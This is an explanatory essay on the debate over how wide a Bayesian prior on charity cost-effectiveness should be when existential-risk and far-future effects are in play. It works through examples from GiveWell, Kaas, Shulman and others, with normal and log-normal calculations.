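# How wide a prior over far-future outcomes should be, and what could settle the question

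## The disagreement and the ideas it rests on

A prior is the set of probabilities someone assigns to the possible answers to a question before seeing a particular piece of evidence. It is wide if it spreads those probabilities over very different answers and narrow if it puts nearly all of them close to a central value. People who compare ways of doing good disagree about how wide a prior should be when an action's effects may last thousands or millions of years, and the width they choose can change which action looks best.

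Suppose a donor with $1 million is choosing between two charities. The first hands out bednets against malaria. GiveWell (2011), which rates charities by cost-effectiveness, noted that several randomised trials and large national campaigns had tested the nets, with fairly similar results. In *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, Steven Kaas (2013) used $1,000 as a round price for saving one life through international aid. At that price, the donor can expect to save about 1,000 people.

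The second is a research group that hopes to make human extinction less likely. Suppose a rough calculation, based mostly on guesses, gives the donor's money a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction. If preventing extinction would allow 10^16 future lives, then by this calculation the gift is worth ten million lives, or ten thousand times as much as the nets.

The donor may well distrust the calculation. But even if there is a 99% chance that it is worthless, the remaining 1% still gives an expected 100,000 lives, a hundred times what the nets achieve. To prefer the nets on these numbers, the donor would have to put the chance that the calculation is right below one in 10,000. The argument over priors is largely about whether and how anyone can justify a probability that low.

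### An example with three outcomes

Kaas illustrates the reasoning with an invented charity, the Center for Inventing Metawidgets. Nobody yet knows what metawidgets are good for. If they are useless, a donation returns 0. If they have some modest use, such as repairing printers, it returns 1, and if they cure lung cancer, it returns 100. Kaas's prior gives these outcomes probabilities of 4,999 in 10,000, 5,000 in 10,000 and 1 in 10,000.

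The expected value of the donation is the average of the possible returns, weighted by their probabilities. The modest outcome contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the spectacular one contributes 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01, so the total is 0.51. The modest outcome contributes 50 times as much as the spectacular one, even though its return is a hundred times smaller.

Now suppose someone analyses metawidgets and gets the answer 100. Half the time, this analysis gives the true return; otherwise, it gives one of the three answers at random. If the true return is 100, the chance of getting the answer 100 is therefore 1/2 + 1/6, or 2/3. If the true return is 0 or 1, the chance is only 1/6. The chance of seeing the evidence under a given hypothesis is called the likelihood. Using Bayes' theorem, we multiply each prior probability by its likelihood, then rescale the results to add up to 1. These new probabilities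 are the posterior.

| True return | Prior | Contribution before | Likelihood of the answer 100 | Posterior | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4999 | 0 | 1/6 | 0.4998 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/6 | 0.4999 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 2/3 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

The evidence favours the spectacular outcome by four to one, so the ratio of the two contributions moves from 50:1 to 50:4. The expected value rises only from 0.51 to 0.54, whereas a donor who took the analysis at face value would have put it at 100.

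That result depends on the prior giving the lung cancer cure a probability of one in 10,000. If the prior had given it one in 100 instead, and the useless outcome correspondingly less, the same analysis, with the same reliability, would leave an expected value of about 4.4. That is eight times higher, and nearly all of it would come from the cure.

The second prior is much wider than the first. Width is usually measured by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, or by its square root, the standard deviation. The standard deviation is about 1.1 in Kaas's version and about 9.9 when the chance of the cure is one in 100. The part of a distribution far from its centre is called its tail, and even a very thin tail can supply most of the variance. For example, without the one-in-10,000 chance, the variance of Kaas's prior would fall from 1.24 to 0.25.

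### The shape of the tail

A more realistic prior over charities covers a continuous range of values. Two such priors can have the same variance but very different tails. Three shapes come up often.

The normal distribution, or bell curve, tends to appear where many small, independent influences add together, as with people's heights. Its tails thin out quickly. About one value in 30,000 lies more than four standard deviations above the centre, and fewer than one in 700 billion lies more than seven above.

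A log-normal distribution tends to appear where influences multiply. The logarithms of the values follow a bell curve, so each standard deviation multiplies the value by a fixed ratio instead of adding a fixed amount. David Barry, a commenter on GiveWell's blog, supposed that the middle 95% of charities treating the parasitic disease schistosomiasis span four powers of ten in cost-effectiveness. One standard deviation is then a factor of ten, and the one charity in 30,000 that lies four standard deviations above the median is 10,000 times as cost-effective as the median charity.

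Barry also showed how much that spread matters. He took an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that it described a charity at the edge of the top 5%. A typical charity would then pay about $4,500 to save a life if charities span four powers of ten, but about $260 if they span only one. (He later noticed that the $100 estimate needs adjusting too, a step he had left out.) A wider prior can therefore make the ordinary charity look worse, if all someone knows is that a good-looking figure comes from the top of the range.

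With a power law, the chance of exceeding a value X falls as X to the power of minus alpha, for some fixed number alpha. If alpha is 1, a charity ten times as good is ten times as rare, however far out one looks. Statisticians call a tail heavy when the probability falls slowly like this. A log-normal tail gets steeper further out. With Barry's factor of ten, charities 10,000 times better than the median are about 700 times rarer than those 100 times better, and those a million times better are rarer again by a factor of about 30,000. Two people can therefore agree about nearly every charity they have looked at and still differ by many powers of ten on the chance of an extraordinary one.

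### The exchange of 2011 to 2013

The dispute began in 2010 over a deworming charity that GiveWell had doubts about. Will Crouch (now William MacAskill) of Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities, defended it. The charity spent about 74% of its money on deworming programmes. Crouch argued that even if it wasted all the rest, the published estimate of $3.40 for each year of healthy life would rise only to $4.60, still far better than the published figure for bednets. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, thought Crouch should also have corrected for the fact that the $3.40 was itself a rough estimate.

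Karnofsky made the objection general in August 2011, in GiveWell's *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)*. He was criticizing people who rank charities by multiplying guesses together. He noted that most diners would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate uses a formula to apply the same instinct. It starts every beer with ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, 3.66, and then adds the real reviews. Three five-star reviews raise a beer's score to only about 3.97, while a hundred raise it to about 4.88.

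The imaginary reviews are a prior, and more of them would make it narrower. The site gave no formal reason for choosing ten. Karnofsky believed that it had once used a larger number, and that its rankings changed dramatically when it switched, with little-known beers overtaking mainstream ones. Choosing a prior for charities is even harder, because the site at least knows the average score of its beers, while nobody knows how much good charities do per dollar on average, or which charities to include in that average.

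Karnofsky proposed treating charity estimates the same way, by pulling each one towards the prior in proportion to its unreliability. He called this Bayesian adjustment, and Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics for him. He mentioned extinction mainly as an example. He had met many people who held that charities working to prevent it must be the best to support, because "any imaginable probability of success" would outweigh everything else. He thought their reasoning would also oblige them to give money to a stranger who threatened some absurdly large harm, a puzzle known as Pascal's mugging.

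Hardly anyone in the discussion defended taking rough estimates literally. Toby Ord, the philosopher who founded Giving What We Can, replied that his group already weighted estimates towards a prior, though informally. Ord questioned the prior's shape. Some health programmes do harm, which a log-normal distribution rules out, and some save as much money as they cost, which makes their cost-effectiveness arbitrarily high. On another forum, in tog's thread *GiveWell's post against "explicit expected-value" giving* (2011), a poster called DanielLC complained that Karnofsky relied too much on the normal distribution, when charities look closer to log-normal. Karnofsky had said that his model could use either distribution, though all his worked examples used the normal one.

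In the comments on GiveWell's LessWrong post, a reader objected that Karnofsky's prior would force him to ignore even strong evidence for a charity that reduces existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Another reader replied that the right way to account for future generations was to use a log-normal prior with high variance. Such a prior allows for options of enormous value but still cuts an estimate heavily when the estimate is uncertain enough. This is a sensible middle position, but "high variance" is vague, and the reader gave no number.

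In November 2011 Karnofsky followed up with a post that set out a fuller model. In it, GiveWell suggested that donors set a minimum for estimated cost-effectiveness and, among the options that meet it, look mainly at how robust the evidence is.

The longest answer came from Kaas in March 2013. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI, paid for and supervised the work. MIRI was the kind of charity whose value was in dispute, which is a reason to check the arguments carefully, though most of them can be checked. Kaas made three claims. First, whoever produced an estimate may already have allowed for the rarity of excellent charities, so a second adjustment would count the same prior twice. Second, in Karnofsky's models, existential-risk work changes from a good idea to a bad one only if the prior makes very large returns almost impossible. Third,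 nobody knows enough to hold such a prior. Kaas was right to regard the third claim as the core of the controversy, because Karnofsky could concede the other two and still say that his experience justified the scepticism.

### What each side holds

Karnofsky's and Kaas's positions are closer than a simple split between narrow and wide priors would suggest. Karnofsky wrote in the 2011 post that a prior drawn from one's own past actions "probably ought to have high variance". He argued that when a rough estimate has a very high variance of its own, even a fairly wide prior can pull it a long way back toward the prior's mean. He rejected the idea that someone with a weak prior may take rough estimates more or less literally, because everyone has some experience of what actions achieve. In GiveWell's experience, the more its staff examined a cost-effectiveness estimate, the more unwarranted optimism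 they found.

He also did not claim that a prior rules out existential-risk work. Replying to Kaas, he said he agreed with the essay's title and always had. In his view, the adjustment rules out only a charity that relies on the size of the stakes without making a strong case for its own impact. A year later, in GiveWell (2014), he broadly accepted that most of the good GiveWell does may come through effects on future generations, and said this made him more interested in reducing global catastrophic risks. He gave only limited weight to the further argument that the number of possible future people clearly outweighs every present-day concern.

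Kaas expected charities to overrate themselves, so he wanted each one investigated on its merits and did not want donors to support whichever claimed the largest impact. But he thought competent work on existential risk would probably still come out best after a reasonable adjustment. The adjustment would have to be enormous to reverse the ranking, and a handful of failed grand schemes is only moderate evidence against the next one.

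Karnofsky and Kaas disagree about how much impact the prior has on a claim such as a 1% chance of saving the world. Kaas quotes Karnofsky as saying "my prior isn't so wide as to have little regressive impact" on such a claim. Kaas can grant that there is some impact, but he denies that it is big enough.

Karnofsky and Kaas disagree about how wide the prior should be and about what kind of argument could show it. Karnofsky treats common sense about what to do as evidence about the width. If a weak prior implies that people should pay the stranger with the absurd threat, he thinks they should strengthen the prior. Kaas answers that a probability has to come from a model of the world, and that nobody may pick one on the grounds that it leads to sensible-sounding decisions. On Kaas's view, the width has to be based on something else, perhaps the record of past projects, physics, or reasoning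 about how likely anyone is to live at a time when so much depends on so few people.

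## What the prior is a distribution over

When Karnofsky and Kaas argued about how wide a prior should be, they were partly talking about different quantities without noticing. Kaas took Karnofsky's prior to be about the good a charity does per dollar, and objected that it made very large returns almost impossible. In a comment on *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, Karnofsky replied that his prior was about the merit of an action "relative to the merits of other possible actions", not about lives saved or anything like it. He denied that it made any particular event extremely improbable.

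Kaas had some excuse, because by 2013 Karnofsky was defending a prior over a different quantity than before. In November 2011, in GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, he had described a prior over the good done by giving $1,000 to a charity. The researcher Carl Shulman objected to the normal distribution he used, and Karnofsky replied that a log-normal prior over lives saved seemed "quite defensible".

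### Five quantities

The *value of the future* is all the good minus all the bad that will happen for as long as humanity lasts. A prior over this value can easily be wide. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), Tarsney and Thomas quote a premise from the philosopher Nick Beckstead, that humanity may survive for "millions, billions, or trillions of years". That range covers six powers of ten, without including uncertainty about how many people will be alive at once.

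Kaas was discussing the *good done per dollar*, an absolute amount such as the number of lives a gift of $1 million saves. If the gift has some chance of preventing extinction, that amount depends on how large the future would be, so uncertainty about the size of the future makes the amount uncertain too.

*Relative merit* is how good an action is compared with the other things the same money could do. Beckstead, commenting on Kaas's essay, suggested that Karnofsky's prior should count an action's ripple effects as well as the lives it saves. Ripple effects are indirect results, such as faster development, lower existential risk or other lasting changes to the distant future. Karnofsky endorsed the comment. On this reading, any comparison of the nets with research on extinction has to include the nets' ripple effects.

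Beckstead's other suggestion was the *foreseeable good* of an action, which is the good someone could rationally have expected from it at the time. He wanted to use the probabilities that people would have reached from the evidence then available if they had made no mistakes of bias, calculation or framing. Suppose a million people each buy a $1 ticket in a lottery with one prize of $500,000. The standard deviation of their actual winnings is $500, but each person could rationally expect to win 50 cents, so their expected winnings have no spread.

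In general, the variance of actual results equals the variance of rational expectations plus the average uncertainty that remains once people have formed those expectations. A prior over foreseeable good therefore never has a larger variance than the matching prior over actual results. This affects what past successes can show. Beckstead compared them to shares that have soared: to refute the view that markets price shares efficiently, an investor has to show that people could have known those shares were cheap. In the same way, a hugely successful health campaign only counts against a narrow prior over foreseeable good if its success was a good bet beforehand. (Data on past programmes often record estimates of cost-effectiveness, and *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law* warns that errors in the estimates make the tail look fatter than it is.)

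The last quantity is the *risk removed per dollar*. Kaas asked Beckstead whether his suggestions amounted to a prior over the percentage of existential risk that a donor could rationally expect to remove with one dollar. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, similarly wanted to compare projects to reduce existential risk by how much each dollar raises the probability of an acceptable outcome. Since no gift can remove more than all of the risk, this prior's upper tail stops at 100%. Estimates below that limit can still differ widely. One person may think that $1 million removes a millionth of the risk while another thinks it removes a millionth of a billionth.

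### Many actions, one future

One of the two $1 million gifts from the start of the report buys nets that save 1,000 people, and the other funds a research group with a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction. Suppose the nets also raise humanity's chance of survival by one in a trillion, because the people they save go on to work, study and raise families. That is a thousandth of the research group's effect. The table gives the value of each gift in lives for three sizes of the future.

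| Future lives at stake | Research group | Nets, direct effect only | Research ÷ nets | Nets with ripple effects | Research ÷ nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 10^16 | 10^7 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 909 |
| 10^30 | 10^21 | 1,000 | 10^18 | 10^18 | 1,000 |

Without ripple effects, the ratio between the gifts varies across 20 powers of ten, just as the size of the future does. Including them narrows that range to five powers of ten, and the ratio never exceeds 1,000. If an action does direct good d and raises the chance of survival by p, it is worth d + pV, where V is the value of the future. As V grows, d becomes negligible and V cancels out of the ratio between two actions' values, which approaches the ratio of their p's.

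Someone can therefore consistently have an extremely wide prior over the value of the future, and over the good done per dollar, while having a fairly narrow prior over relative merit. But the narrowness depends on how large the ripple effects are, and the one-in-a-trillion figure is invented.

Kaas tried to estimate one. He supposed that a poor country of 100 million people changes the date at which humanity settles space by one month in total. Saving one of its citizens then brings that date forward by about 25 milliseconds. He combined this with a model by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, in which each year of delay puts about one galaxy in 6.3 billion permanently out of reach. On these figures, saving 1,000 people is worth about as much as reducing the chance of extinction by one in eight million billion. The research group would then be about eight million times better than the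 nets, rather than 1,000 times better as in the table.

Kaas counted only speed here. He accepted that economic growth might also make the future safer or more dangerous, and that effect could easily be larger than the one he calculated. Alexandrie and Eden give a formal reason to take lasting effects seriously. They find in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective* that standard population models allow other interventions with lasting benefits to be at least as cost-effective as reducing extinction risk, though whether ordinary aid has such benefits is a separate question.

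In a 2014 essay, Brian Tomasik argued more generally that charities rarely differ by astronomical factors. In his example, one charity scores 1,000 on its main purpose and a rival scores 1. Adding three side effects for each brings the totals to 1,030 and 7, so the ratio falls from 1,000 to 147. He also pointed out that people move between causes. If 5% of the people who join a useless cause later move to a valuable one, recruiting for the useless cause is about 5% as good as recruiting for the valuable one. He suspected that many charities differ by a factor of at most 10 to 100 in expected value. He thought a factor of 10^30 would require the side effects to cancel with "razor-thin exactness".

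This is a good argument against a ratio of 10^30 but a much weaker one for a ratio of 100, because the ceiling on the ratio depends on how much of the benefit spills over from one cause to another. The ceiling is 20 if 5% spills over and a million if one millionth does, and we can't tell from the general argument which is right.

Ben West replied in *Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude* (2014) that effects may multiply. He simulated charities with ten qualities, each scored at random from 0 to 10. The totals clustered around 50 when he added the scores, but the charities differed by many orders of magnitude when he multiplied them. Tomasik conceded that talent, logistics and hard work can multiply inside an organisation, but he thought the organisation's effects on the world mostly add up. Suppose the goodness of the world is peace times philosophical progress.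 A charity changes each only slightly ("No charity can double the amount of peace in the world," Tomasik wrote), so the product of the two changes is negligible, and the total effect is roughly the sum of the effects of each change.

West's next point, which seems to be his best, is that handing out twice as many nets should also double the extra schooling they make possible. If ripple effects grow in proportion to the direct effect, they don't change the ratio between two net charities. So ripple effects are a reason for a narrow relative prior mainly when comparing different kinds of work, such as nets and extinction research. They do much less to narrow the gap between a good net charity and a bad one.

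### Harm

The discussion so far has assumed that every action does some good. A log-normal prior requires this assumption because it covers only positive values. Ord had already objected to the assumption. In the comments on Karnofsky's November 2011 post, he added that the upper tails of normal and log-normal distributions are both too thin. His own rough prior was a mixture of normal, log-normal and more skewed distributions.

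Shulman's neater suggestion, which Kaas passed on in the comments under his essay, was to multiply two variables. The first represents the direction of the effect and is normal, with a good part of its probability below zero. The second represents the scale on which the charity operates. It is always positive and has a heavier tail.

Suppose direction has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the charity has about a 46% chance of doing harm. Suppose scale is independent of direction and log-normal, with a median of 1, and that one standard deviation multiplies it by 10. The mean scale is then about 14, and the expected value of the charity is 0.1 × 14, or 1.4. If one standard deviation multiplies scale by 100 instead, the mean scale is about 40,000 and the expected value is about 4,000. With this wider prior, changing the mean of direction to −0.1 makes the expected value about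 −4,000. If the mean of direction is zero, the expected value is zero however wide the prior over scale is.

A wide prior over scale magnifies any tilt toward good or harm in the prior over direction. It gives no reason to support a charity unless something else suggests that the charity does more good than harm. One of Kaas's commenters made this point about risks that people create, such as those from AI, which money for the wrong group can make worse. Kaas agreed that his essay did not address this and said he had meant it to cover charities whose effects were mostly positive.

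Ripple effects can be harmful too. In GiveWell's *Flow-through effects*, Karnofsky held that economic development and "general human empowerment" are likely to be substantially positive, citing how much the quality of life has improved since the Industrial Revolution. He added that GiveWell had done much less research on this than he would like. Tomasik was unsure whether economic growth makes the far future better or worse. If his doubt is justified, ripple effects may make the net effects large enough to matter without making them good.

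Ratios are also a poor measure when harm is possible. Tomasik's claim is about the size of effects, whatever their sign. As a commenter on West's post observed, a charity worth −5 and one worth +400 differ in size by a factor of only 80, but nobody would call them similar. The difference of 405 is more informative for a donor.

### The charity doomsday argument

Shulman attacked thin-tailed priors with an argument that he did not want anyone to accept. He set it out in a comment on Karnofsky's November 2011 post:

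1. If humanity has a reasonable chance of building a lasting advanced civilisation, some charitable projects are immensely cost-effective. Tracking asteroids is an example.
2. On a normal or log-normal prior, it is overwhelmingly likely that no charity is immensely cost-effective.
3. Therefore humanity will die out early, stagnate or have a cramped future.

The conclusion follows from the premises. But it would be very odd if people could learn that humanity is almost certainly doomed just by consulting their feelings about charities, so Shulman concluded that something was wrong with the prior.

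Both premises look strong if the prior is about the good done per dollar. Kaas estimated that the asteroid programme cost roughly $100 million and reduced the chance of extinction over a century by one in a million. That is a reduction of one in 100 million per $1 million spent. With 10^16 future lives at stake, each $1 million saved an expected 100 million lives, 100,000 times as many as the nets save directly.

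If a log-normal prior is centred on the nets and each standard deviation is a factor of ten, the asteroid programme is five standard deviations out, which is a one-in-3.5-million event. But the United States alone has more than a million registered non-profits, and a million independent draws from this prior would have about a one-in-four chance of including at least one that good. So this prior is compatible with a future of 10^16 lives, or ten billion births a century for a hundred million years.

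If the future held 10^30 lives, the asteroid programme would be 19 standard deviations from the mean, with a probability of about one in 10^80. No realistic number of charities would make such an outlier likely. The argument therefore works against Karnofsky's log-normal prior only if the future may be far larger than the long one already considered. It works against a normal prior even if the future is much smaller.

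Shulman then imagined living to see spacecraft settle the galaxy, with blueprints, historical records and visitors from other stars to confirm it. Anyone who held such a prior, he wrote, would have to conclude that they had gone insane or that a conspiracy had faked the evidence. Karnofsky replied to Kaas's version of this worry with an example. If someone picks a whole number at random between 1 and 10^100 and announces it, the listener's prior for that number was at most about one in 10^100, but the listener is right to believe the announcement.

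Shulman has the better argument here, although the example shows that tiny priors can give way to evidence. The announcement is strong evidence for that exact number because a liar would have been very unlikely to pick it. Someone faking the settlement of the galaxy, by contrast, would fake exactly what Shulman describes. The evidence for settlement can never be stronger than the odds against a hoax or a delusion, and those odds are nowhere near 10^80 to one.

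Beckstead's reply is more damaging because it changes what the prior is a distribution over. In 2011 he had sided with Shulman and called Karnofsky's prior implausible as a general prior. By 2013 he thought that the doomsday argument failed once the prior included ripple effects. If ordinary actions also shape the far future, then a huge future raises the value of nearly everything, and no charity has to be far better than the rest. Premise 2 may well be true of relative merit, but premise 1 then needs the further claim that asteroid tracking affects the future immensely more than ordinary spending does, which Shulman's argument does not include.

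Karnofsky also objected to premise 1 for a reason that does not depend on ripple effects. Someone may expect humanity to survive because the risk of extinction is low. Or they may think the risk is high but doubt that the reduction will come from a donation to one of today's charities. It might come instead from many small actions together or from a charity in the far future, or the useful projects might attract enough money without the donor's help.

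The appeal to low risk does little to help his case, because asteroids were already a tiny risk, and removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction still saves 10^24 lives in expectation if 10^30 are at stake. His doubt about donations is more serious, since a gift achieves little if somebody else would have paid. To apply that doubt to asteroid tracking, he would have to hold that others would have provided the few million dollars a year it cost. In *Doomsday rings twice* (2019), Andreas Mogensen examines a related argument that starts from how unlikely we are to be among the most important people who will ever live. He finds that we can escape it in a similar way, by becoming much less confident that we can affect the long run.

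### Which quantity a decision needs

A donor choosing between two gifts needs to know which has the better expected effect, given what anyone can know now. The donor should therefore compare the gifts by their foreseeable good, including ripple effects and harms. The total value of the future matters only to the extent that the gifts change it. If both gifts do nearly all their good by making survival more likely, and neither works better in large futures than in small ones, the donor can rank them by risk removed per dollar alone.

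The measure is not enough if a gift mainly changes how good the future is, for instance by improving institutions. Karnofsky (2014), in *The Moral Value of the Far Future*, noted that the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. By that definition, almost any contribution to human progress might reduce existential risk, so the measure loses much of its simplicity.

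Karnofsky also suggested in that post that placing an overwhelming value on the future may lead to the same choices as placing a merely large value on it. The table supports this for gifts with ripple effects, since going from 10^16 to 10^30 lives only raises the ratio from 909 to 1,000. The absolute amount still matters to a donor weighing the far future against something else, such as a special duty to people alive today.

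Bayesian adjustment also requires the estimate and the prior to be about the same quantity. An estimate that the research group saves ten million lives is an absolute figure. To adjust it with a prior over relative merit, the donor first has to divide it by the value of the nets, including their ripple effects, which gives 909. A donor who leaves out the ripple effects will adjust 10,000 instead, and may blame the research group's estimate for an error in the value of the nets.

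We also can't choose a prior over actions independently of a prior over possible worlds, and no reply to the charity doomsday argument refutes this part of it. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to a world with 10^30 future lives in which asteroid tracking works as Kaas calculated. They must then give at least a 1% chance to a project that saves 10^22 lives for each $1 million. If their prior over the good done per dollar gives such a project one chance in 10^80, their two priors contradict each other.

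The contradiction does not show which of the two priors should change. Kaas remarked in a footnote that it is unnatural to put a prior on effectiveness itself rather than on the things that make charities effective. That favours starting with a prior about the world and working out what it implies for actions. Karnofsky preferred to start from actions, because he thought his intuitions drew on far more information, from many reference classes, than he could write into a model. But nobody has watched an action's effects unfold over thousands of years, so experience provides little direct evidence about the good done per dollar in the long run.

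A narrow prior over relative merit avoids the contradiction because it can hold in both small and enormous worlds. It still implies that, in all of them, ordinary good works change humanity's prospects by more than a tiny fraction of what targeted work does. That fraction differs by a factor of nearly 8,000 between the invented figure in the table and the one Kaas calculated.

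## How the width of the prior changes the answer

When a donor combines a prior with an estimate of the same quantity, the posterior depends on how wide the prior is compared with the estimate error, the random gap between the estimate and the true value. When both distributions are normal, the calculation takes a few lines of algebra. Log-normal distributions add one more term, which can matter more than the estimate itself.

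### Normal priors

Suppose the prior is normal with mean m and standard deviation s. The estimate is x, and its error is normal with mean zero and standard deviation e. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior probability of a true value v is proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum:

−(v − m)²/(2s²) − (x − v)²/(2e²) + a constant

Because this is quadratic in v, the posterior is normal too. Its mean is the value of v at which the sum peaks, where the slope is zero:

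(v − m)/s² = (x − v)/e²

Solving for v gives

posterior mean = (m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

So the posterior mean is the average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. The estimate's share of the weight is w = s²/(s² + e²), and the posterior variance is s²e²/(s² + e²).

In Karnofsky's examples, the prior has a mean of 0, which represents an average charity, and a standard deviation of 1. The estimate is always 10. If the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 1, the prior and the estimate get equal weight and the posterior mean is 5. If the error's standard deviation is 10, the estimate gets 1/101 of the weight and the posterior mean is about 0.1. But if the prior's standard deviation were also 10, the posterior mean would again be 5.

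Karnofsky then let the error grow with the estimate, setting its standard deviation to X when a rough calculation gives X but the right answer could easily be 0 or 2X. The estimate then gets 1/(X² + 1) of the weight, and the posterior mean is X/(X² + 1). Once X exceeds 1, a higher estimate makes the charity look worse, because the posterior mean falls from 0.5 when X is 1 to about 0.1 when X is 10 and about 0.001 when X is 1,000.

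Karnofsky contrasted this with a donor who thinks the estimate has a 99.99% chance of being worthless, and so values the action at 0.0001X. If X is a million, even this heavy discount gives a value of 100, while his formula gives one millionth. The donor assumes a one-in-10,000 chance that the value is X, however large X gets, whereas under a normal prior that chance shrinks toward zero as X grows.

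For a prior with standard deviation s, an estimate this rough can produce a posterior mean of at most s/2. In GiveWell's November 2011 post, Karnofsky worked out what happens when several independent, equally rough estimates agree on X. With K of them, the maximum rises to s√K/2, so four estimates double it and a hundred multiply it by ten. Making the prior ten times wider therefore raises the maximum as much as collecting a hundred such estimates.

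This is why GiveWell advises looking mainly at how robust the evidence is. Karnofsky warned that formal estimates of the same charity usually share data and assumptions, so they are far from independent. Kaas added that if all the estimates check the same step of an argument, they can help only so much, because the other steps stay as uncertain as before.

The decline past X = 1 comes from assuming that the error grows as fast as the estimate. If the error stayed the same size, a higher estimate would always give a higher posterior mean. Ord doubted the assumption and suggested an error of half of X or the square root of X. With half of X, the curve still turns down, but its maximum height is 1 instead of 0.5. With the square root, the posterior mean is X/(X + 1), which never turns down.

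Karnofsky replied that for back-of-the-envelope estimates, the chance that the charity is just average should stay about the same however high the estimate goes. That requires the error to grow in proportion to the estimate. He also said that if he had calculated that bednets save a life for $0.0001, he would have suspected a mistake. I think most people would, but that suspicion doesn't require a fixed rule linking the error to the size of the estimate. A donor who is unsure how large the error is will take an absurd figure as a sign that the estimate is bad.

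### Log-normal priors

Karnofsky held that the same analysis works for log-normal distributions if one applies it to logarithms. This is right, except that the last step must average the outcomes themselves, not their logarithms. Ord pointed out that a certainty of saving 100 lives and an even chance of saving 10 or 1,000 have the same average logarithm, yet the gamble saves 505 lives on average. Karnofsky agreed that nobody should treat the two as equal, and said that his model did not require it.

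To get from the logarithm back to an average number of lives, a donor has to add a term for the spread. If the logarithm (to base ten) has mean μ and variance τ², then

median = 10^μ

mean = 10^(μ + 1.15τ²)

The 1.15 is half the natural logarithm of ten. With natural logarithms, the extra term is half the variance. (*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* gives it as half the standard deviation, which is the same number in Kaas's example because the standard deviation there is 1.) The extra term is why the mean scale in Shulman's model rose from 14 to 40,000 when one standard deviation went from a factor of ten to a factor of 100.

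A charity has an estimated value of one million, in units where 1 is an ordinary result. The estimate's error has a standard deviation of two powers of ten and averages zero in logarithms. If the prior has a median of 1 and a standard deviation of one power of ten, the estimate gets 1/(1 + 4), or a fifth, of the weight. The estimate's base-10 logarithm is 6, so the posterior mean of the logarithm is 1.2, which makes the posterior median about 16. The posterior variance of the logarithm is 4/5, which makes the posterior mean about 8 times the median, or about 130.

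The table repeats the calculation for three widths. The middle columns keep the prior's median at 1, and the last two keep its mean at 1.

| Prior standard deviation, in powers of ten | Prior mean, if median is 1 | Posterior mean, if prior median is 1 | Prior median, if mean is 1 | Posterior mean, if prior mean is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 14 | 130 | 0.07 | 16 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 200,000 | 0.000025 | 1,000 |

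### Two ways to widen a prior

"Widening the prior" can mean two different things. If the median stays fixed, widening the prior leaves the typical charity as it was and adds extraordinary ones, so the average rises. If the mean stays fixed, the typical charity must become nearly worthless to offset the extraordinary ones. The mean and median of a normal prior are the same, so the distinction doesn't arise there, which may be why it got little attention in the 2011 debate.

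The difference can change the donor's decision. Suppose the donor could instead support a well-tested charity worth 100. With a standard deviation of one power of ten, the uncertain charity is the better choice if the prior's median is 1, but the well-tested charity is better if the prior's mean is 1.

Whether the prior has a median or a mean of 1 also changes how much of the answer comes from the estimate. If the widest prior in the table has a median of 1, the donor already expects 40,000 from a charity picked at random, and an estimate of a million raises that only fivefold, to 200,000. If the prior has a mean of 1, the same estimate raises the expected value from 1 to 1,000.

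Whether to hold the median or the mean fixed depends on what the donor knows. A donor who has looked closely at many ordinary charities knows something about the median, while one who knows the total good that all charities do and their total spending knows the mean. Barry's schistosomiasis example fixed neither, because he assumed he knew where the top 5% began. People rarely have direct evidence about any of these three for effects on the far future.

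A donor who is unsure about the width still faces the problem. Suppose the donor is 99% confident that the standard deviation is 0.5 and gives the remaining 1% to a standard deviation of 2. If both priors have a median of 1, an estimate of a million is about five times as probable under the wide prior as under the narrow one, so the probability that the wide one is right rises to about 5%. The posterior mean is then about 10,000, although the donor was nearly certain of the narrow prior, which alone would give a posterior mean of 4. If both priors instead have a mean of 1, the estimate is more probable under the narrow one, and the posterior mean is about 3.

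The word "unbiased" is similarly ambiguous, as Guy Srinivasan noticed in the comments on GiveWell's August 2011 post. The table assumes that estimates are unbiased in logarithms, meaning that they are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. With an error this large, such estimates are on average 40,000 times too high, because a few of them are enormous. For estimates to average out to the true value, most of them have to be far too low. An estimate of one million then implies a higher true value, and a prior with a mean of 1 gives 4, 130 and 200,000 for the three widths instead of 2, 16 and 1,000. Srinivasan still found that very uncertain measurements rarely justify a large posterior estimate.

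### When the prior and the estimate barely overlap

In Karnofsky's example with an estimate of 10 and an error of 1, the posterior mean of 5 is five standard deviations from both the prior's centre and the estimate, so the donor ends up confident of a value that neither the prior nor the estimate supported. Commenting on the LessWrong copy of GiveWell's post, Yudkowsky objected that the prior and the evidence could not both be correct. He thought anyone who gets such a result should admit to being confused instead of multiplying the two together.

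Another reader took the graphs to be artificial examples meant only to show how the adjustment works. That is a reasonable defence of the graphs, but Yudkowsky's point still matters to anyone who applies the formula.

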